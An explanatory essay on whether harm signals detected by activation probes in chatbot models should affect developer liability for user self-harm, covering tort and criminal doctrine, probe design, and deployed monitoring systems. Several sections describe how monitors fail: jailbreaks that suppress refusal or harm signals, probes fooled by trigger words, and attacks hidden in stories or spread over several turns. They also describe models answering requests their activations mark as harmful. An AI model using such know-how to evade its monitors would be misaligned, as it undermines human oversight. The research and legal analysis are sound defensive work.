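# Whether Harm Signals Inside AI Models Should Affect Developer Liability

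## The question and the legal ideas behind it

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them step by step until it produces a reply. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Researchers can train small classifiers, known as probes, to detect a particular property from activations. Probes can often detect harmfulness, because the activations for a dangerous request differ from those for an innocent one, however the model answers. The company that runs the model could use probes to check for that difference. The legal question is whether failing to do so should affect the company's liability if someone is hurt.

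Suppose a company runs a chatbot that handles 1,000,000 conversations a day. In 100 of them, the user is planning serious self-harm. The model's activations distinguish many, but not all, of those 100 conversations from the rest. One of the 100 users dies, and the family sues the company.

The figures are invented but fairly realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The invented company's rate is 0.01% of conversations, or one in 10,000, which is lower, as expected for a narrower category, though OpenAI counted users and messages rather than conversations. OpenAI also compared the problem to screening for a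 disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A flag is therefore a reason to look at a conversation, but it may well be a false alarm.

### Three ways to miss a signal

The family's case depends heavily on what the company had done before the death. The company may have had a monitor that flagged this user's conversation, and done nothing about it (the ignored signal). It may have had a working monitor but switched it off or never looked at the output (the unread signal). Or it may have had the model, the activations and the engineers to build a monitor, but never built one (the unbuilt monitor).

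The evidence differs greatly among the three cases, even though the death is the same and the family may feel that the blame is too. With an ignored signal, the company has a record about this particular user from before the death, and the dispute is over what it should have done with that record. With an unread signal, much depends on why nobody looked. A company that turned off a monitor because it produced thousands of false alarms is in a better position than one that turned it off because its lawyers disliked what it was finding. The doctrine of willful blindness is meant for the second kind of company. With an unbuilt monitor, the company's files contain nothing about this user, so the family has to show that the company had some duty to look.

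### What it means to say that a model represents harm

Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, has 34 layers, and each layer computes 2,560 numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) tested whether a simple classifier, called a probe, could use the activations for the last token of a social media post to separate posts about self-harm from other posts. Given one post of each kind, Gemma's best probe scored the self-harm post higher about 97% of the time on one collection and about 82% of the time on another, which had more figurative language. The study used posts rather than chatbot conversations, and its four models were all small, but it still fairly illustrates what "the activations distinguish many of these" means.

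Whether the model thereby "represents" self-harm depends on how the word is defined. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how several disciplines use the term, starts from a very weak sense, in which any internal state that carries information about something represents it, whether or not anything uses the information. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also requires that the wider system use the information and that the internal state play a causal part in what the system does. The usual example is a model that researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found the state of the board in its activations, altered those activations, and saw the predicted moves change. The stronger claim needs an experiment of this kind because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*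 (2026) points out, being able to decode information from a model does not show that the model uses it.

The weak sense is enough for most of the legal argument, because a company can act on a reliable difference in activations without settling whether the model relied on it. The stronger sense matters only if the family wants to argue that the model itself knew, and even then someone would have to explain why the model's state counts as the company's.

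Checking activations may also catch risks that a company would miss by reading only the conversations. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) found that probes detected risk in the runs of AI agents more reliably than guard models, which are separate systems that judge whether a text is safe. If that holds for chatbots, activations will reveal some users in danger whom ordinary filters miss.

### Who was in a position to look

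The three parties in the example have different access to the model. The developer trained it and holds its weights, the learned numbers that define it. The deployer offers it to the public, and the user types prompts into it. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a practitioners' guide to criminal liability for generative AI, makes slightly finer distinctions. A "creator" builds a model, an "operator" builds one and also offers it through its own interface, and an "integrator" puts someone else's model into its own service, as a bank might do with a customer service chatbot.

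Operators and integrators can both see what users write, but whether they can see a model's activations depends on how they access the model. A bank that rents a model over the internet normally receives only text, so it would need the developer to run a probe on its behalf. If the bank instead downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines, it can read everything, including the activations. It would be odd to fault a company for failing to read numbers it never received, so the example assumes the simplest arrangement, in which one company is both developer and deployer.

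### Civil and criminal liability

The family is suing for money in a civil case, where they generally have to show only that their claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and the penalty can be a fine or prison. A company can be a defendant in either kind of case.

Criminal and civil cases over the same product can end differently, as they did for Ford's Pinto, a car whose fuel tank was prone to catch fire in collisions. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto, arguing that executives knew of the flaw and put savings first. The jury acquitted the company, as Just Security recounts. In a civil suit over the same model, a California appeals court upheld punitive damages against Ford in 1981. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on culpability for AI systems,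 cites that decision for its use of Ford's internal cost-benefit analyses as evidence of what the company knew.

Criminal law poses a further obstacle to prosecuting a company for not reading its chatbot's activations. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, a failure to act unaccompanied by any action is a crime only if the statute defining the offense says so or another law imposes a duty to act. A prosecutor would probably answer that the company did act, since it offered the chatbot to the public. This is a decent answer, but it shifts the case from the unread activations towards the decision to launch.

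### From purpose down to liability without fault

Most American states use the Code's classification of mental states, according to The ALI Adviser, a publication of the same institute. The Code lists four mental states. Strict liability ranks below them and requires no fault.

| State of mind | What the prosecutor or plaintiff must show | Claims that commonly depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The defendant's conscious object was to bring about the result | Aiding and abetting a crime; conspiracy |
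| Knowledge | The defendant was aware of a fact, or practically certain of a result | Most ordinary crimes; fraud |
| Recklessness | The defendant consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Reckless homicide; punitive damages in many states |
| Negligence | The defendant should have been aware of the risk, or failed to take reasonable care | Ordinary suits over injury or death |
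| None (strict liability) | The product was defective, or the activity abnormally dangerous, and someone was hurt | Parts of products liability; a few hazardous activities |

Under the Code, proof of a more culpable mental state also satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, and civil suits work much the same way in practice. A family that can show the company knew about this user will have little trouble showing that it should have known. An ignored signal is therefore valuable evidence even in a negligence case, which doesn't require proof of knowledge.

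Purpose can mostly be set aside, because no one supposes that the company wanted its user to die. Prosecutors have struggled to prove it even against companies that had plenty of warning. The Justice Department charged FedEx over shipments for illegal online pharmacies, alleging that federal agencies and Congress had told the company about the practice several times. It dropped the case four days into trial. Just Security concludes from this and similar cases that knowledge combined with indifference is generally not enough for accomplice liability.

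Knowledge is a harder question because it depends on exactly what the company knew. A company that has measured its own traffic knows that about a hundred of today's users are planning to hurt themselves, but not which ones. Where a crime is defined by its result, the Code's definition of knowledge requires practical certainty that the conduct will cause that result, and the company is not practically certain that its chatbot will cause any of these users' deaths. A flag on a particular conversation brings the company closer to the required knowledge, but still falls short if most flags are false alarms.

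A company is reckless only if it was aware of the risk, though it need not have been certain of harm. The guide's example is *People v. Knoller*, in which two dogs killed a neighbor after roughly 30 earlier incidents of threatening or uncontrolled behavior and repeated advice to muzzle and train them. California's Supreme Court held that implied malice, the mental state for the murder charge there, requires awareness of engaging in conduct that endangers another's life. According to Just Security, a developer could face prosecution only if its conduct were comparably bad, meaning that it had received credible, repeated warnings of specific and serious harm and had decided to leave out feasible and widely recognized safeguards. Ignoring a signal could amount to that if there were enough flags and enough people had seen them, but failing to build a monitor could hardly do so on its own.

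Conscious disregard also matters in civil cases because it can lead to punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are added to the plaintiff's compensation. Section 3294 of the California Civil Code allows them on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes despicable conduct in "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have shown that disregard, or have authorized or ratified the conduct. A flag that reached only a log file or a junior reviewer may therefore not be enough. The section defines fraud as intentional misrepresentation, deceit or concealment of a material fact known to the defendant, with intent to cause injury or to deprive someone of property or legal rights. A company that advertises that it watches for users in danger after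 quietly turning the monitor off would meet this definition if the plaintiff could also prove the intent. A company that never built a monitor probably would not, unless it claimed to have one.

Most suits of this kind will involve negligence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property, which AI developers owe to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. Civil negligence is easier to prove than criminal negligence, which under the Code requires a gross deviation from what a reasonable person would do. The plaintiff still has to prove causation. However careless the company was, a family will find that difficult if the model's activations did not distinguish their relative's conversation from others.

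Products liability law covers injuries from defective products. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mix of strict standards and ones closer to negligence, varying a good deal from state to state. In 2024 they found little case law on whether software is a product, and the most common answer was that it is not unless it comes inside a physical product. Where a strict standard applies, liability depends on what the company sold rather than what it knew, and the model's activations become evidence that a safer chatbot was possible.

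### Constructive knowledge

Under the doctrine of constructive knowledge, or constructive notice, a court treats someone as having known a fact that they didn't know but should have discovered. This is probably the most important idea in this area for signals a developer never read and monitors it never built. Two accident cases show when it helps a plaintiff and when it doesn't.

In the first, a train killed a driver at a crossing on a private ranch, and the family argued that the ranch should have evaluated whether the crossing was safe. The driver was a licensee, roughly someone on the land with permission but not on business with the owner. For licensees, Texas law required proof that the owner actually knew of the danger. The Supreme Court of Texas ruled for the ranch in *Union Pacific Railroad Company and Ezra Alderman Ranches, Inc. v. Elsa Prado* (2024). The court reasoned that even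 if the ranch had neglected a duty to evaluate the crossing, that would show at most that it should have known of the danger. Circumstantial evidence proves actual knowledge only when it makes that knowledge "a virtual certainty". An official report described a similar fatal accident at the crossing, but there was no evidence that anyone at the ranch had seen it.

In the second case, *Beverly Meadow v. D & G Limited Assortments, Inc.* (2014), a grocery store's automatic door closed on a customer and broke her leg. An expert blamed failed presence sensors and pointed out that a timer held the door open for a few seconds anyway, so most customers would get through safely and the fault would stay hidden. The owner's manual called for daily safety checks, and a bright yellow decal on the door listed the steps, but the owner had never read the manual and saw no need for inspections because nobody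 had complained. The Court of Appeals of Tennessee explained that constructive notice applies where someone "could have discovered the fact by proper diligence" and was in a position that created a duty to inquire. It sent the case back for a jury to decide, because a jury could find that proper checks would have revealed the fault in time.

A failure to check defeated the claim in Texas but allowed the one in Tennessee to proceed, mainly because only the Texas claim required actual knowledge. The chatbot company's failure to build a monitor is therefore weak evidence under any law that requires actual knowledge, but may be strong evidence under ordinary negligence. An unread signal from a monitor falls somewhere in between. The monitor's output is on the company's own servers, whereas the accident report in Texas was in someone else's files.

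The store's manual also included an instruction to look. A family suing a developer for not building a monitor would need some other basis for claiming that the developer should have looked, such as a statute or an established industry practice, and it is far from clear that reading activations has become an established practice.

No reported decision known as of December 2026 rests on a model's activations, although people have sued over chatbots and self-harm. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit filed in San Francisco alleging that ChatGPT's lack of safeguards drove a man with bipolar disorder deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. *Operational Agency* argues that courts should treat an AI system's own predictions as evidence of what its maker could foresee, by analogy with the internal risk assessments that manufacturers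 already have to answer for. No court is known to have adopted this proposal.

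## How harm signals are read from a model

The chatbot company in the example has a harm signal to ignore only if somebody has built a probe that produces one. Building a probe is fairly routine for a company that already runs the model. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

### Building a linear probe

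The company starts with a collection of exchanges between users and the model, and labels each one harmful or harmless. Some harmless examples need to look harmful, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, or the probe may learn to detect the subject rather than the danger. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that detects requests for help with hacking. Security experts selected and labeled innocent questions about past cyberattacks to include among its examples.

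Detecting harm signals may not require labeled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons, the single units of a network, in open models could detect harmful text without any training. The neurons usually performed less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

Next, the company runs every exchange through the model and records the activations. Let x be the list of activations at one token, w a list of weights of the same length, and b a constant. The probe's score for that token is then:

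p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here w·x means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products. The sigmoid function converts any total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 3 gives about 0.95, and a total of −3 gives about 0.05. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until harmful exchanges tend to score near 1 and harmless ones near 0.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's monitoring system uses this formula. Its probe computes a score at every token, so the system can stop a reply partway through. A single token can score high by accident, so the probe averages the totals over 16 tokens during training and keeps a running average in use. Suppose one token has a total of 4 and the fifteen before it each have −3. Alone, that token would score 0.98, enough to cross most thresholds,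 but the average total is about −2.6, which gives a score of only 0.07.

Each label covers a whole exchange, even one that opens with chemistry homework and turns to weapons only at the end, so ordinary training would push up the probe's scores for the homework too. Anthropic's method gives the most weight to errors on the tokens that the probe already scores highest. The homework then has little effect on training, while a high score in a harmless exchange carries a heavy penalty.

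Finally, the company picks the threshold at which a score becomes a flag. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent users. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that detects hacking, built at the developer Reflection AI. The probe caught 65.0% of harmful passages with the threshold set to flag at most 1% of the harmless sessions in the validation data, and 93.1% with the limit raised to 5%.

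Kramár and colleagues set their threshold with a formula that weighted the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, because attacks are rare and the researchers wanted to almost never flag an ordinary user. That seems reasonable, but a family's lawyers would still want to see such a formula, because it records how many missed cases the company would accept to avoid flagging other users.

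### Passing doubtful cases to a larger classifier

The Anthropic and Google DeepMind designs use the probe largely to decide which conversations a larger classifier should examine more closely. That classifier is itself a language model that reads the text. A company could instead block every conversation that its probe flags.

The larger classifier takes far more computation to run. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running Gemma 3 4B, one of the small models from the self-harm study, as a separate classifier would take roughly 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many. The probe needs so few because the monitored model has already computed the activations to write its reply. In an earlier paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham,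 Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

If the probe wrongly escalates a conversation, the company pays for a little extra computing and the user normally still gets an answer, so the first threshold can be low. Anthropic's system escalates everything above that threshold to the classifier, then combines the two results, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, a combination of this kind did better than either one alone, apparently because probes and text classifiers tend to make different mistakes.

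Google DeepMind's design has two thresholds. It allows requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends only those in between to a language model.

Two-stage monitoring makes it harder to argue that a company ignored a signal. The logs may show that the probe gave a conversation a high score and that the larger classifier then rated it safe. In that case the company did respond to the signal by checking it, but the check failed. The family would have a better argument if the company had built the probe but never set up anything to check the conversations it flagged.

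### Harmful requests that the model answers anyway

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models don't reliably refuse every request that their activations mark as harmful. A probe can therefore detect harm signals that the model doesn't act on.

Zhao and colleagues looked at activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the standard formatting that follows it, just before the reply begins. The informative cases were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, activations for the harmful requests that the model answered were similar to those for the harmful requests that it refused. By the end of the formatting, they were closer to those for the harmless requests that it answered. The activations thus reflected whether the request was harmful at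 the end of the request, and whether the model would refuse it at the end of the formatting.

Subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a harmfulness "direction", a list of numbers that works much like a probe's weights. Doing the same with accepted and refused requests gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

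To test whether the model used the harmfulness direction, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The model answered "No" for a request about making a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction to its activations changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". If the harmfulness direction merely triggered refusals, adding it should have reinforced the "No". Showing that a model represents harmfulness in the stronger sense requires this kind of experiment.

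Users sometimes get past a model's refusals with specially constructed prompts called jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal while the activations still marked the request as harmful. Retraining a model to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on its harmfulness signal. When they used that signal as a detector, it performed about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a dedicated safety classifier.

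In the cases that Zhao and colleagues describe, the company's own computers produce a usable warning and a harmful reply in the same conversation. This makes it harder to excuse the company for not reading the signal, and perhaps for not building a monitor, than if models gave harmful answers only when their activations showed no sign of harm. The evidence only partly fits the family's case, because the examples are harmful instructions, such as a request for help making a bomb, and a user in despair may never ask for anything harmful.

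Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that the harm signal is sometimes missing while a model reads the request. They tested three kinds of jailbreak. The first suppressed only the refusal signal, the second only the harm signal, and the third both. A probe that read only the request could therefore miss the second and third kinds.

The signal returned once the model began to answer. Chua and colleagues averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply and found strong harm signals for two kinds of jailbreak and a weaker but distinct one for the third. They also found that the harmfulness and refusal directions had the same structure in all five model families they examined. A company that monitors replies as well as requests will have more warnings, though some will arrive after the harmful reply has begun.

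Chua and colleagues then used the two directions in a training method called Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling (HARC). It retrains a model so that harmful text activates both directions together, which makes the model more likely to refuse whenever the harm signal appears. The average success rate of attacks fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 on Qwen 2.5 7B, and the models did not refuse more harmless requests. A developer can therefore use the harm signal during training without monitoring any conversations, which is relevant to whether a safer design was available.

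### Monitors that companies have built

The Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI monitors differ in what they look for and which text they cover.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model monitored | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Beam |
| Harm targeted | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Hacking | Hacking |
| Text covered | Requests and replies | Requests only | Requests and replies |
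| Type of probe | Linear | Small neural network that weighs tokens by importance | Small neural network with a memory of earlier tokens |
| Second stage | Classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 | Language model, for uncertain cases | None |

Anthropic tested its system on live traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, a company with 1,000,000 conversations a day would escalate 55,000 and flag 500.

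The system used about 40 times less computation than Cunningham and colleagues' baseline, which ran a larger classifier on every exchange and flagged slightly less traffic (0.038%). The probe accounts for a roughly eightfold reduction. The rest came from two-stage screening, newer models and other engineering.

A flag rate does not measure how much harm a system misses. To find out, Anthropic had people spend about 1,700 hours trying to defeat the safeguards. They found one serious vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts.

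Google DeepMind tested a system that combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash and passed fewer than 10% of cases to Flash. It made fewer errors than Flash alone at about 1/50 of the cost, but the error bars are wide, so it is safer to conclude that accuracy was similar and the cost much lower. Kramár and colleagues also warn that probes can fail on kinds of input missing from their training data, such as very long prompts. Their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, reported in its January 2026 highlights that both Google DeepMind and Anthropic had deployed systems in which a probe screens traffic first.

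Reflection AI's probe is small, with about 350,000 adjustable numbers, but Alfano and colleagues trained it on more than a million labeled passages. Each passage is a single request, action or explanation within a longer session, so the probe learns to locate harm as well as detect it. Its detection rate was 93.1%, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used Kimi K3, a large language model, to read the text. The researchers had calibrated both to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. The comparison somewhat favors the probe because it specializes in hacking, while Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model that got one attempt at each passage.

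The probe's false alarm rate depended heavily on what users were doing. It flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in the main test, but 0.56% of 3,217 harmless sessions in a separate collection of coding work.

Alfano and colleagues also recorded when the flags came. In 1,865 of the 2,828 sessions that contained harmful passages, the first flag came before or during the first harmful passage. It came afterward in 795 sessions, and the remaining 168 had no flag. The timing matters for causation because a flag that arrives after a harmful reply can't have prevented that reply, although it might have prevented the next one.

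This monitoring slows the model less when the probe runs on its own chip. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the model's output by only 0.6% when it ran on an additional graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs these models. But the model was already using four such chips, so adding a fifth meant 25% more hardware. When the probe shared the existing chips, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first word of a reply rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The 4.8% figure is probably the better guide for a small operator.

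OpenAI also uses probes, but to look for misbehavior by its own models. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the bottom layer of the company's internal monitoring system, with a model-based reviewer above them.

None of these monitors targets self-harm. Alfano and colleagues note that extending probes to other harms requires suitable training data, clear policies and separate evaluations for each category. The family could show that large developers know how to build and run probes, but it would need more evidence that a good self-harm probe was feasible, and the study of social media posts provides only a little.

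### Who can read the activations

Anyone who runs a model with public weights, like the bank that downloads an open model, can read its activations, and this is practical even for very large models. In *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale*, Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, describes how it modified the software that runs Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, to record activations. The job took one night. Alfano and colleagues have made their probe work with vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models. The developer that released the weights would normally see neither the bank's conversations nor the activations.

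A probe wouldn't help a deployer that receives only text, because each probe works with the activations of the model it was trained on. The deployer could run the conversation through an open model and probe that one instead, but it would then have to pay for a second model, which removes much of the reason to use a probe. It could also use an ordinary text classifier, or ask the developer to send a harm score with each reply. The developer could send a score without revealing the activations, so the obstacle is more commercial than technical.

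The activations can be recomputed later, so nobody has to save them at the time. Alfano and colleagues obtained theirs by running recorded sessions through Beam, including sessions that other models had produced. If the chatbot company had kept the user's conversation and the same version of the model, the company or an expert witness with access to both could recompute the activations months after the death. The result would indicate what a probe could have detected, but if the company had never built a monitor, it would not show that the company ignored a signal.

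## What a harm signal proves and what it does not

Suppose an expert witness recomputes the activations from the dead user's conversation and reports that a probe would have scored it at 0.97. That score means the activations closely resemble those of the examples that somebody labeled harmful, so its value as evidence depends on what the labels recorded. A juror could easily mistake it for a 97% chance of harm.

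### Four things a high score might mean

| What the score might show | What the probe would have to learn from | Why a court might care |
|---|---|---|
| The text is about a harmful subject | Labels for topic | Little reason on its own |
| The user intends harm | Labels for what users really intended | Whether the company knew, or should have known, that this user was in danger |
| The reply will help the user do harm | Labels for replies | Whether the chatbot contributed to the injury |
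| Harm will follow | Records of what happened to users afterward | How foreseeable the injury was |

Most harm probes learn from labels on requests. Either someone judges whether each request asks for something harmful, or a researcher assumes that every prompt in a collection of harmful prompts is harmful. These labels capture something between the request's subject and the user's intention. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) treats a request's harmfulness as depending on its text, the user's intent and the context, including the user's role and authorization. A security analyst studying a malicious program and a criminal adapting it may use nearly the same words, and the words are the only evidence available to a probe. Similarly, a nurse, a novelist and a person in despair might all ask the chatbot the same question about overdoses.

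Liability usually depends on intention, help and outcome because a lawsuit is about an injury and the conduct that led to it, and talking about suicide is not an injury.

A probe can instead learn to predict whether the model's reply will be unsafe. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes on labels for requests and labels for replies. When a user asked Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model declined, the request probe's score was 0.998 and the reply probe's was 0.069. Both scores were correct, because the request was harmful and the reply was not. The reply probe used activations from before the model had written anything, and its AUROC on Llama was 0.983. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random unsafe reply above a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On three other models,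 the reply probe's AUROC was between 0.889 and 0.938. Other AI models had judged which replies were unsafe, so the probe may have learned some of their mistakes.

If the chatbot had given the user who died sound crisis advice, a high request score would do little to show that the chatbot caused the death. Predicting the death would be even harder, because the Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI probes all learned from judgments about text, not from records of what users went on to do.

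### Probes that learned the wrong cues

Some probes do not even detect harmful subject matter reliably. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that probes mostly learn trigger words and the phrasing typical of instructions. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful questions and one of ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same collections. But they detected only 0% to 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a collection not used to train them, depending on the model and the training data.

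Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by making harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classed 63% to 92% of the altered prompts as harmful. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program).

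A simple classifier that counted words and short word sequences, without using the model, usually scored above 95% on the familiar collections. This comparison is weaker evidence than the altered prompts, because a test on which both methods score almost perfectly can't show whether they rely on the same cues. The training data was also narrow, with at most 500 prompts from each collection, a tiny fraction of what Reflection AI used.

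*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, describes a more direct test. Removing the most telling words from the prompts cut the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. That is much worse than guessing, because the probes now usually ranked harmful prompts below harmless ones. Li and colleagues, who got a similar result, point out that an AUROC near zero shows a reversed ranking rather than lost information. The experiment is good evidence that these probes depended on particular words, but not that the activations contained nothing else.

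Holding out whole datasets is a more realistic test, since a company's users do not write like the people who compile benchmarks. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 datasets with about 105,000 examples of attacks, harmful requests and ordinary text, repeatedly training a probe on all but one dataset and testing it on the one left out. On Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 under ordinary testing to 0.912 on held-out datasets. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

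Many of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless texts, so a probe could get the label right by recognizing which dataset a text came from, without detecting harm. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the activations 89% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap.

The false positive rate also varied widely. At the default threshold, the Llama probe flagged 0.4% of one held-out set of everyday instructions but 17.4% of a set of ordinary business emails. A company that quotes a single false positive rate in court should have to say what traffic it measured.

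Schwarz came closest to testing the problem of the nurse and the person in despair. The main test used 70 pairs, each with a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic in similar wording. Probes for five models had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on broad test data, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the pairs. With their thresholds unchanged, the probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs, but also 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

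Within a pair, the probes gave the harmful request the higher score 83% to 93% of the time. The scores reflected something about what the user was asking for, but they varied so much between topics that no single threshold worked well. Other types of probe trained on the same broad data wrongly flagged at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

### What better data and designs can fix

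Training probes on matched pairs can fix much of this. When Schwarz did so for three of the models, AUROC rose to 0.980–0.995, and it stayed between 0.930 and 0.982 on two other collections of pairs. The probes still may not have been detecting intention, because word-counting classifiers trained the same way reached about 0.95.

Google DeepMind's results show how much a probe's design can affect what it misses. One probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 88% of hacking requests buried in very long ones. Adding long prompts to the training data cut this to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. A redesigned probe, which averages scores over ten-token windows and keeps the highest average, missed only 3% without training on long prompts. It still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that another model had disguised as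 stories.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a probe that looks for evidence in several parts of a text before flagging it. This requirement reduced false alarms from biological terms in legitimate professional conversations. A similar design might help with the nurse's question about overdoses, although a short question has few parts to compare.

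Even simple probes can generalize well. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, used only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples per model and reached an average AUROC of 0.982 across 12 small models. The test data included HarmBench, where the probes in *False Sense of Security* had failed. The two studies differed in training data and in how they extracted activations. In Llorente-Saguer's training data, the harmful prompts always ended with a full stop and the harmless ones usually didn't, so he removed the final punctuation from every prompt to ensure that a probe couldn't score well just by detecting full stops.

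An AUROC of 0.982 still leaves room for many mistakes. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, Llorente-Saguer's best method caught about 80% of harmful ones, while a dedicated safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 caught only 30%. For a company handling a million conversations a day, performance at a low false positive rate matters far more than AUROC.

### From a flag to a probability

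The company in the earlier example has 1,000,000 conversations a day, 100 of them with users who are planning serious self-harm. We assume that its probe has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, that a second stage keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, and that the two stages make their errors independently. All of these figures are hypothetical.

| | Users planning self-harm | Other users | Share planning self-harm |
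|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the probe | 90 | about 1,000 | about 8% |
| Still flagged after the second stage | 81 | about 10 | about 89% |

The share in the last column is the precision of the flags. For the probe alone, the calculation is:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is the share of all conversations that are truly harmful, here one in 10,000. On a test set that was half harmful, the same probe would have a precision of 99.9%, so benchmark results can mislead a court even when they are accurate. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks for probes on one Llama model. F1 combines precision and recall, so it would also fall sharply if harmful cases were as rare as one in 10,000.

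The assumed false positive rate is also optimistic. The redesigned probe from Kramár and colleagues flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, seven times the assumed rate, though it was designed to detect hacking. At the roughly 80% recall and 1% false positive rate that Llorente-Saguer measured, the company would get 80 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of flags would be correct. With 90% recall, a flag would be more likely right than wrong only if the false positive rate were below about one in 11,000.

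The second stage improves precision so much because we assume its errors are independent of the first stage's. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and text classifiers tend to make different mistakes. But if both stages reacted to the same alarming words, the second might keep 20% of the false flags instead of 1%, leaving 200 false flags beside the 81 true ones and lowering precision to 29%. Together, the two stages also miss 19 of the 100 users, and the user who died may have been one of them.

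The company can thus be almost certain that some of its users are in danger without having good reason to believe that any particular user is. If it picked 50 of the probe's flags at random, there would be about a 99% chance that at least one was true, but each flag would have only an 8% chance of being true. Knowing the error rates gives the company general knowledge about its traffic, but it needs a second check to gain specific knowledge about a user. Whether general knowledge is enough for liability depends on the legal test.

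Both sides can use the 8% figure. The company will say that eleven out of twelve flags are wrong. The family will say that danger was more than 800 times as likely for a flagged user as for an average one, and that this was ample reason to look more closely. The family has the better argument if a closer look would have taken little time or money.

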